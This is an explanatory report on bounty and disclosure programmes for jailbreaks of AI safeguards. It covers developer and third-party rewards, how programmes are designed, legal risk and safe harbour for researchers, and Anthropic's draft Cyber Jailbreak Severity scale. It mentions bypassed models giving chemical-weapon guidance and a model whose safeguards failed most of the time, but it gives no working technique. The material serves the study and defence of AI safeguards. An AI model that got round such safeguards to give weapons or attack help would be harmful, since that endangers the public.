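Anthropic also has three programmes, and a finder could easily choose the wrong one. Its security bounty on HackerOne excludes bypasses, harmful content and hallucinations. As of May 2026, Anthropic asks people who find such problems to email the company instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that finders outside the private bounties have nowhere safe to report a bypass involving biological or chemical weapons. They can email it to Anthropic, but the company offers no reward for these reports.

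The second programme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal bypass. The bypass must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, which Anthropic shares only with people it has accepted. Anthropic uses an internal guide to score how detailed and accurate the answers are, and the payment depends on the score.

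Participants apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. This is valuable because someone who looks for bypasses on an ordinary account has to pay for access, and may lose it if the developer mistakes the testing for real misuse.

The maximum reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2024 programme also covered cybersecurity and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the scope has since narrowed to biology.

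In July 2026 Anthropic added an unpaid programme for cyber bypasses in Fable 5, also on HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as much more open than the others. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may report the same technique to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged narrow cyber bypass. That plausibly explains the timing, but the subject matter also makes a practical difference. Anthropic could publish a long list of forbidden cyber activities without helping anyone carry them out, whereas a list of good test questions about biological weapons could itself help an attacker.

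### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google pays for several kinds of AI flaw, including theft of a model's parameters and attacks that make an AI system act against its user. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts the maximum payment at $20,000, for the most serious kind of flaw in one of Google's most important AI products. Google does not pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content. It says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers that people use the feedback tools in its products.

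Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. The other was a form for illegal content, which came with a warning that Google might not act on a report. Neither had anywhere to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer. Feedback buttons may be good enough for counting minor failures, but a report of one offensive answer leaves out most of the useful information about a universal bypass.

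Microsoft changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to refine how it judged and priced reports. It also publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. This gives finders a better idea of how the company will judge a report than a list of categories would, though only for flaws that are in scope.

Meta restricts its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes problems with its models from its bounty but provides an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and couldn't tell whether the company had ignored the problem.

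In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal bypasses. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had none. By late 2026 OpenAI also had one. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded bypasses when Barton-Cooper and Gleave checked that August.

### Payment from third parties

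A finder whose bypass works on a Google or Meta model can still get paid for it, though not by the developer. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, as it stood in June 2026, covered models from more than a dozen companies, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Fable 5. These were its prices:

| Type of flaw | Reward |
|---|---|
| Revealing a model's hidden instructions | $100 |
| Bypassing safeguards to get restricted content | $500–$1,000 |
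| Escaping the environment in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Planting harmful or misleading material in a model's data or output | $5,000 |
| Extracting a model's weights or details of its architecture | $15,000 |

0DIN marked the $100 reward as not applicable for nearly every model. It also did not accept bypasses that get information about illicit substances from Anthropic's models, and for some other companies' models it also excluded copyright violations. These are among the easier kinds of forbidden output to obtain, so without the exclusions 0DIN would probably have to pay for many trivial reports.

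0DIN pays at most $1,000, a fiftieth of OpenAI's reward for a universal bypass in biology. The comparison is a little unfair because 0DIN does not require a bypass to be universal, but it also lists no higher price for one that is. Someone who finds a very powerful bypass therefore has little financial reason to report it to 0DIN.

Contests also pay for bypasses. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes for tactics that work on models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contests suit people who enjoy looking for bypasses, but are less useful to someone who already has one and needs to report it quickly.

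### How to design a bounty for bypasses

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for these programmes. The two bodies distinguished "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay, from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes", which don't. According to Professional Security, they drew on AISI's experience of judging an earlier Gray Swan contest and testing the safeguards of frontier models, and on the NCSC's research.

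Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the two agencies' advice. The developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Before opening the programme, it should do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. The agencies warned that a programme does not by itself make a model safer, and that sorting the reports could take a lot of work.

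By these standards, the scope of OpenAI's biology challenge is excellent, because a prompt either gets all five answers or it doesn't. The Safety Bug Bounty does worse, because a finder can't know in advance whether the exception for bypasses will apply. Anthropic's cyber programme is in between, because its list of forbidden activities is detailed but it may still be unclear whether a particular piece of code counts as an exploit.

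The agencies left several matters open, including what incentives to offer and how public a programme should be. Developers have answered these questions differently:

| Programme | Bypasses in scope | Reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biology | $50,000, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biology | Up to $35,000, on a sliding scale | Accepted applicants |
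| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber bypasses in Fable 5 | None | Anyone |
| 0DIN | Most kinds, on listed models | $500–$1,000 | Anyone |

The two developers therefore pay only people they have selected, and the developer programme that anyone can use pays nothing. Selecting participants lets a developer check who is asking for dangerous biological information, keep the test questions secret, and limit the number of reports it has to read. But it relies on the best finders applying before they find anything. Someone who discovers a bypass by accident, or who has no experience to put on an application, must be accepted before they can submit a report. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests giving such people a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, where they could show what they can do.

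An open programme gets more reports from more kinds of people and gives everyone a legitimate place to send a bypass. It works best where the developer can describe what it wants without revealing anything dangerous. A developer could combine open and invitation-only programmes by accepting reports from anyone but sharing the secret questions only with selected testers. If an outsider's technique looked promising, the developer could test it on those questions itself and pay according to the result. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this combination for biology.

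Paying only for universal bypasses directs the money to what Anthropic considers the main danger. It also gives the developer a workable rule for what to reward, and avoids a stream of claims for bypasses that unlock one mildly forbidden answer. But a narrow bypass can still matter a great deal if the answer it unlocks is dangerous enough. A developer could address this by also paying for narrow bypasses, but only in the few areas where a single answer could do serious harm.

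A flat reward is easy to understand, and finders can tell whether a technique has earned it, but a graded reward gives them a reason to report partial successes. As an invented example, suppose a researcher thinks 200 hours of work would give a 5% chance of finding a universal bypass. At $50,000, the expected reward is $2,500, or $12.50 an hour. Adding a 30% chance of a partial success worth $5,000 would raise it to $4,000, or $20 an hour. This is why a large headline reward may attract less work than its size suggests, and why OpenAI's decision to drop the fixed $10,000 prize mattered.

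Anthropic's sliding scale avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but participants can't see the scoring guide, so a finder who receives $4,000 can't check whether the work deserved $20,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to someone independent. Publishing the general criteria seems right, but the developer would still have to keep the reference answers secret, because they contain the information the safeguards exist to protect.

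### The complaint that bounties pay too little

The Effective Altruism Forum post complains more specifically that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six reports at the time of writing, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250. That is the programme's minimum, so everyone it paid in those months received $250.

These figures cover only the Safety Bug Bounty. They leave out the Bio Bounty, whose reward was then $25,000, and the security bounty, which had paid for hundreds of flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes bypasses except in special cases, so the figures mostly reflect payments for hijacked agents and similar problems, and show very little about what OpenAI pays for a bypass.

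The post also gives July 2025 as the start of the programme, but OpenAI announced it as new in March 2026. The difference matters because six rewards in a year would be a much worse record than six in a few months. OpenAI may have run a private version before the launch, but its announcement doesn't mention one. DIGIT reported two rewards averaging $500 in the first few days, which fits a programme that had just begun.

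The post also treats the 50% reproducibility rule as a condition for every report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it to hijacked agents. The post quotes more flexible wording from the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts attacks that work only some of the time if the effect is serious and the finder can show that the result wasn't due to chance.

The post offers three possible explanations for the low payments: OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, too few people know about the programme, or the company is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. It describes the first as the most likely. The available figures don't show which is right, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected or why. Six payments from 1,000 good reports would be alarming, while six from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone had heard of the programme.

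The post's best suggestion is that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reason for each decision. This would help finders avoid wasted work and let outsiders judge whether a company is being fair. For most bypasses, a developer could describe the kind of output obtained and how reliably it appeared without giving away the technique.

### Reports written by AI

Higher rewards also attract bad reports, which language models have made very easy to write. A convincing software report used to require some knowledge of the software. Now someone can ask a chatbot for twenty reports and send them all to a bounty in the hope that one is right, and the company has to pay someone to read each one.

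In July 2026 the software platform GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Real flaws are arriving faster too, so a company can't solve the problem by rejecting everything that an AI helped to find. OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI, which it drew from the PHP programming language project, lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

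Bypass reports are harder to sort than most bug reports. An engineer can often test a software flaw by running a proof of concept, but checking a biology bypass requires an expert to judge whether the model's answer is accurate. A model that no longer refuses can still give wrong answers that sound confident, and a finder without that expertise may mistake one for a real weapon recipe. Finders can also use AI to produce near-duplicate reports in bulk.

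The fixed questions that OpenAI and Anthropic use also let the developer test a submitted prompt automatically and discard it if the model refuses, before an expert reads anything. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that a language model could grade submissions against set criteria. That should work reasonably well for rejecting obvious failures, but it is riskier for deciding payments, since finders would have an incentive to learn what the grader scores highly.

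Companies have tried other ways to discourage poor reports. Under its security bounty, Anthropic may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable", and it requires finders to check every flaw and supply a working proof of concept. OpenAI's November changes instead increase the reward for a good report, since a reliable proof of concept saves its engineers time. Piao and colleagues found two vendors with rules on researchers' use of AI. One required researchers to disclose when AI had helped to create a report. Disclosure alone doesn't help much with triage, because careful researchers use AI as well. A proof of concept is a better test, and for a bypass the equivalent is the exact prompt and a success rate that the developer can check.

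## Legal risk, confidentiality agreements and safe harbour

A finder has to attempt a bypass many times to give the developer a reliable success rate, but the terms of service usually forbid even one attempt. Finders who work alone therefore risk losing their accounts and, though it is less likely, being sued. Those who join a paid bounty get permission to test but give up the right to talk about the results. Safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban finders who follow stated rules, reduces the risk of bans and lawsuits but does little about the restriction on discussing results.

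### Terms of service and account bans

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited getting past safeguards. The companies could close the accounts of people who did so or take them to court. In their documentation, the companies often welcomed independent research but did not make clear when they would allow such testing.

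Bans are a more realistic worry than legal action. As of March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't judge how common these suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons.

Longpre and colleagues describe most fully the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, who reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such bans at hundreds of dollars, and say that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) points out that Southen opened new accounts and finished the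 project.

Southen was investigating copyright, but the same document also describes a case involving bypasses. Researchers testing bypasses on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, had their accounts suspended because of repeated failed attempts, so they ran only a small experiment on it. They reported no trouble when testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Longpre and colleagues likewise describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. A finder may therefore test for months without consequences and then lose an account without warning.

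Losing an account can also end a researcher's other work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws.

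Some researchers avoid the risk of losing their accounts by testing open-weight models on their own computers. This is a poor substitute for testing deployed systems, because the classifiers and monitoring that protect a hosted model run on the developer's servers.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It allows both private lawsuits and prosecutions. Someone who finds a bypass normally has a valid account, so a developer would probably have to argue that they exceeded their authorised access by breaking the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues think developers could use the law this way, but note that its application to attacks on AI models is complicated.

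Their closest example from generative AI is The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit rather than attacking a safety researcher, but the allegation would not reassure safety researchers.

The risk of prosecution is lower. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing. It also defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", and many companies say that a bypass is neither. Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw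 Disclosure* that their company had urged the department to protect good-faith AI research as well.

Neither the policy nor a developer's permission makes illegal output legal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content, especially images and video, can be a crime in some places, even in a test.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Some of the software in an AI system is probably copyrighted, so researchers feared that a safeguard might count as such a measure and bypassing it as circumvention.

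The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for one to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, among others, asked the Office to extend it to other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted its recommendations in full. The Office's reasoning still largely favoured researchers, because it concluded that section 1201 probably didn't apply to what they were doing, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

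Under section 1201, a measure controls access only if people ordinarily have to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. The U.S. Copyright Office applied this test to the three barriers researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A login system passes the test, because the user has to enter a password or key. But the researchers were using valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even when the user has no authorisation to use them.
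- **Rate limits.** These only require users to send fewer requests. Someone who waits before trying again is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through them without any special information. The Office also saw no evidence that the system processes a bypass prompt differently from any other prompt.

The Copyright Office found that the research was restricted by contracts and their enforcement. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

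A finder accused of violating section 1201 could cite this analysis, but a court could disagree with it. The analysis is a recommendation, and the Office called the record behind it thin in places. It also covers only the conduct that researchers described, so someone who broke into a login system to reach a model could still violate section 1201 and other laws.

A Section 1201 exemption already covers good-faith security research, and nobody opposed renewing it in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Supporters of the AI request worried that it would not cover problems such as bias. The exemption looks secure for now because the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will review from scratch (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewals would last until October 2030. The first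 comments on proposals for new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

### What a bounty participant signs away

Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty may use their free access to the model only for authorised red-teaming. Under the non-disclosure agreement they sign, they may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose almost anything else.

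The most important restriction bars participants from disclosing bypasses, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Anthropic's summary of the terms gives no end date for this restriction and no deadline for the company to answer requests for consent. Read literally, the restriction also prevents a participant from warning OpenAI or Google that the same technique works on their models. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme has no such restriction.

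A second group of restrictions covers the test questions, the models being tested, and details of the classifiers and other safeguards. A participant who leaves out the technique could still break the agreement by explaining which safeguard failed. The agreement also bars participants from identifying one another. This protects people who don't want their names linked to biological weapons, but makes it harder for a journalist to find several participants and compare their accounts.

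The last term lets Anthropic use, store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely, "without further obligation to Participant". Anthropic can therefore publish a bypass that its finder has to keep secret, and nothing in the summary requires the company to credit the finder.

OpenAI's April 2026 terms for its GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty are shorter and at least as broad. The non-disclosure agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". "Findings" could include failed attempts, which would be useful evidence that the safeguards work. "Communications" presumably includes any message in which OpenAI explains why it rejected a report, so a finder who thinks the decision was unfair can't publish the exchange.

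Anthropic says only that its agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, but there are good reasons for much of the secrecy. Anyone can copy a published bypass. Even after one developer blocks it, it may work on another company's model, or a small variation may get around the fix. The biological test questions are hazardous too, and if they leaked, the developer would have to write new ones.

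Researchers object that they get no public credit and that outsiders cannot check the fix. Credit matters to academics, who need publications, and to freelance testers, who need to show clients their work. The lack of a check matters to everyone else, because the person best placed to dispute a developer's claim that a bypass is resolved is the finder, who has agreed not to discuss it. Longpre and colleagues add that when researchers share sensitive findings with only a few close contacts, the work becomes harder to reproduce.

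Some information warrants tighter restrictions than other information. There is no obvious reason ever to publish the test questions, but a technique usually becomes less dangerous once the affected developers have blocked it. There seems to be less reason to make participants get permission to say that they found a universal bypass in May and that it still worked in August. That disclosure would tell an attacker very little and give the developer a reason to make sure the fix worked.

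### What safe harbour promises

A finder outside these programmes can speak more freely but has less protection. Longpre and colleagues drafted a safe harbour clause to protect such finders. Under it, the developer promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure policy. It also agrees not to make DMCA claims, treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the finder, the developer will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

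The value of such a clause depends on who decides what good faith means. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, which let them withdraw the protection from any finder who embarrassed them. HackerOne recommends that the company and the finder try to agree, and look to accepted research practice if they can't. It also says that protection should apply from the start of the research, not from when the finder submits a report, and that a company should not be able to remove it afterwards. HackerOne advises finders to ask the company before running a borderline test.

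A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. If someone finds a bypass in a shop's chatbot that runs on Claude, the shop could sue even if Anthropic had promised not to. A statement from Anthropic that the research was in good faith might help the finder in court, but it would not end the case.

A company can't promise that the state won't prosecute. Longpre and colleagues say that guaranteeing protection against criminal charges may require legislation, although a policy such as the Justice Department's can help. A company's safe harbour clause still has some indirect value, because the CFAA punishes unauthorised access and it would be awkward to prosecute someone for access that the computer's owner had authorised in writing.

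Piao and colleagues examined 264 vendors and found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the 48 disclosure policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the 120 that did not. The other 96 vendors had no disclosure policy, so only about 54 companies, roughly a fifth of the sample, offered safe harbour.

Even this count overstates the protection for people who look for bypasses, because the study recorded whether a policy had a clause, not how much the clause covered, and very few policies list bypasses as in scope. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

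Other parts of a policy can also weaken the clause. One vendor prohibited "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which could describe almost any serious test. Among the policies that did not mention AI, 36% required legal compliance, but three-quarters of those named no particular law. A finder who has to obey "all applicable laws and regulations" learns very little about what is allowed. Some policies also exclude people from certain countries, often because of export controls.

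### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

A developer that promises not to sue researchers can still ban their accounts, so in 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. The first is the legal safe harbour described above. Under the second, a "technical safe harbour", a developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers who follow its rules.

A researcher testing a bypass and a criminal using one can look the same in the logs. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. In the first, independent bodies such as universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each body gets its own access keys, so the developer can trace any misuse to that body and hold it responsible. Meta has already used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. In the second,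 the developer can still suspend accounts but has to offer a transparent appeal and restore access to anyone who was doing good-faith research.

Approval in advance is safer where the output itself is dangerous, because an appeal comes after the user has already received it. But like the invitation-only bounties, advance approval doesn't help someone who finds a bypass by accident. Longpre and colleagues also warn that developers could choose only a few partners or leave out their critics. An appeals process is open to everyone and would be easier to introduce, though it leaves the researcher without an account while the appeal is pending.

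Proponents of a safe harbour say criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection depends on what a person did. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less so for bans, because a developer may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone who is asking about pathogens.

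In return for safe harbour, researchers agree to report flaws promptly, respect other people's data and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. Anthropic's bounty, by contrast, sets no end date for confidentiality.

In 2025 a larger group of 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise its three proposals. People who find flaws should use a standard report form and follow a checklist for good-faith research. Developers should protect researchers who follow the rules, and set up reporting programmes and bounties that cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass reports to everyone affected, set publication dates for sensitive flaws and help handle requests for more time.

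The paper also includes legal wording for developers to adopt, in which they promise not to take legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke the rules. This is a useful change of emphasis from 2024, when the promise applied only as long as the researcher complied. A company that wanted to sue would need some evidence of a violation, not just doubts about the researcher's good faith.

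The authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell disclosure programmes, so they would benefit if developers followed the advice. This helps to explain why the two companies have put so much effort into promoting it, but is not a reason to reject it.

### What companies and US states have done since

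Before the 2024 paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues noted that it was still somewhat unclear which activities the new wording protected. For example, a hobbyist with no university post might not count as doing academic research.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard clause that companies can adopt for their programmes. It explicitly covers "safety bypasses", and HackerOne says it follows recommendations from the 2024 and 2025 proposals. A badge on the programme's page shows finders whether a company has adopted it. Once a company has switched it on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes it harder for the company to drop the promise quietly during a dispute.

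New programmes on HackerOne get the older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but each company has to opt in to the one for AI research. Opting in does not change which reports a programme accepts, so a company can promise not to sue someone for testing a bypass and still refuse to pay for the report.

State legislatures have done less for researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. They create no offences or liability for researchers, but they don't give them a safe harbour either.

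Disclose.io thinks the laws could still affect researchers indirectly, though it calls this an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks suspicious. The legal thresholds are very high, at 25 deaths in New Jersey's bill and more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in others. But developers can't wait to see how much harm a user causes, so they restrict the capabilities that might lead to it. Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use AI to test other systems, but the same pressure would apply to people testing a model's own safeguards, whose requests look even more like misuse.

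Connecticut's law is the most careful on this point. It defines a cyberattack as access to a system "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages the integrity or availability of the system or its data. A security test that the system's owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, but notes that it only excludes authorised tests from the risks a developer must plan for. The definition does not stop the developer from treating such a test as misuse and closing the tester's account.

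## How developers rate and fix a reported bypass

Once a report arrives, the developer decides whether the bypass is real, how serious it is and what to change. The finder usually sees little of this process, but since July 2026 there has been a public draft scale for rating bypasses that help with cyberattacks.

### From report to fix

The report first has to reach someone who can judge it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers often provide no clear route to the right team, so they have had to contact people they knew at the developers to get their findings noticed.

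The developer's staff then try to reproduce the bypass. Suppose the finder got forbidden output in 31 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 62%. At that rate, five attempts in a row would all fail less than 1% of the time, so if the staff get five refusals, chance is an unlikely explanation. They are more likely to be testing a different version or access route, or a colleague may already have changed a safeguard. They should rule out these causes before closing the report.

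Next, the developers measure how widely the bypass works by trying the same technique on other forbidden requests. Unlike the finder, they can also see which safeguard failed. The classifiers may have missed the request or the answer, or they may have worked as intended on a request the company never meant to block. An expert then judges whether the output would really help an attacker. The company uses these findings to rate the bypass's severity, which determines how urgently it acts.

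After choosing a fix, the staff should test it on the reported prompt, on reworded versions and on harmless requests that look similar. Confirming that the bypass now rarely works takes many tests. At 95% confidence, 20 refusals in a row are still compatible with a success rate of almost 14%, and the staff need about 300 in a row to show that the rate is below 1%.

Finally, the developer should tell the finder what changed and invite them to try to bypass the fix. A fix that blocks only the wording in the report will pass a careless internal test, but the person who invented the technique will probably get around it within a few hours.

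### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for how dangerous a given bypass is. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
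|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new (0) | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
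| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps someone who already knows how to attack computers. Ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models, assuming they already have the bypass technique. A bypass that takes a week of expert prompting and then produces something no human expert could have written scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

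The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a bypassed model lists 40 possible flaws in a program and only two are real, an expert still has to work out which two, so the score goes down.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for discoverability, which covers techniques that testers could find with standard red-teaming effort. The lowest step is ambiguous. An easy trick that a trusted finder has reported privately could score 0 because it is confidential, or full marks because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The higher score seems safer, since the finder's silence does little to protect such a trick.

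The developer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). The scale is meant to be exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If each level were three times as serious as the one below, a critical bypass would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell's example is a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a common attack on databases) of the kind found in many tutorials. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

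Under the other rule, the developer may raise the computed level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the bypass becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

The scale needs this discretion because adding the scores underrates very dangerous but narrow bypasses. Suppose a bypass lets someone find one devastating flaw in widely used software, but the technique is difficult, confidential and works on nothing else. It gets 4 for capability gain and could get 0 on every other axis, the same total as a bypass that scores 1 on each. The developer can correct this by raising the level, but the draft doesn't require it to.

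The floor also restrains the developer less than it seems to, because the developer chooses the four scores. A developer who wants a lower level can give the bypass 2 for breadth instead of 3.

### How time and publication change the score

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal. Today the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Capability gain would be zero, so scoring would stop and the bypass would be rated CJS-0.

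This baseline can move within months. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues analysed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits on its own (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Using simple techniques in simulated tests, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated the model highly for cyber capability. Anyone can now get from GLM-5.3 some of the capability that previously required bypassing a better-protected model, so the same bypass should score lower for capability gain than it did in June.

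That correctly measures how much danger one bypass adds, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards lower the official severity of everyone else's bypasses. A developer could justify leaving a bypass open because a rival's model gives the same help, and the rival could use the same argument.

Publication changes the score in the opposite direction. In an invented example, a researcher gets a model to write working exploits for several types of flaw, but only after a lot of skilled prompting. Anthropic's top score for capability gain is 4, and the example assumes the same maximum for the other axes.

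| Axis | Reported privately | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

If, again only for this example, each level above CJS-0 covered four points, the private report would be CJS-2 and the public post CJS-3. Posting the technique raises the discoverability score from zero to the maximum wherever the cut-offs lie, even though the model hasn't changed. The score for ease of weaponization stays the same at first because it already assumes the attacker has the technique. It could rise later if other people turn the post into a prompt that works on the first try.

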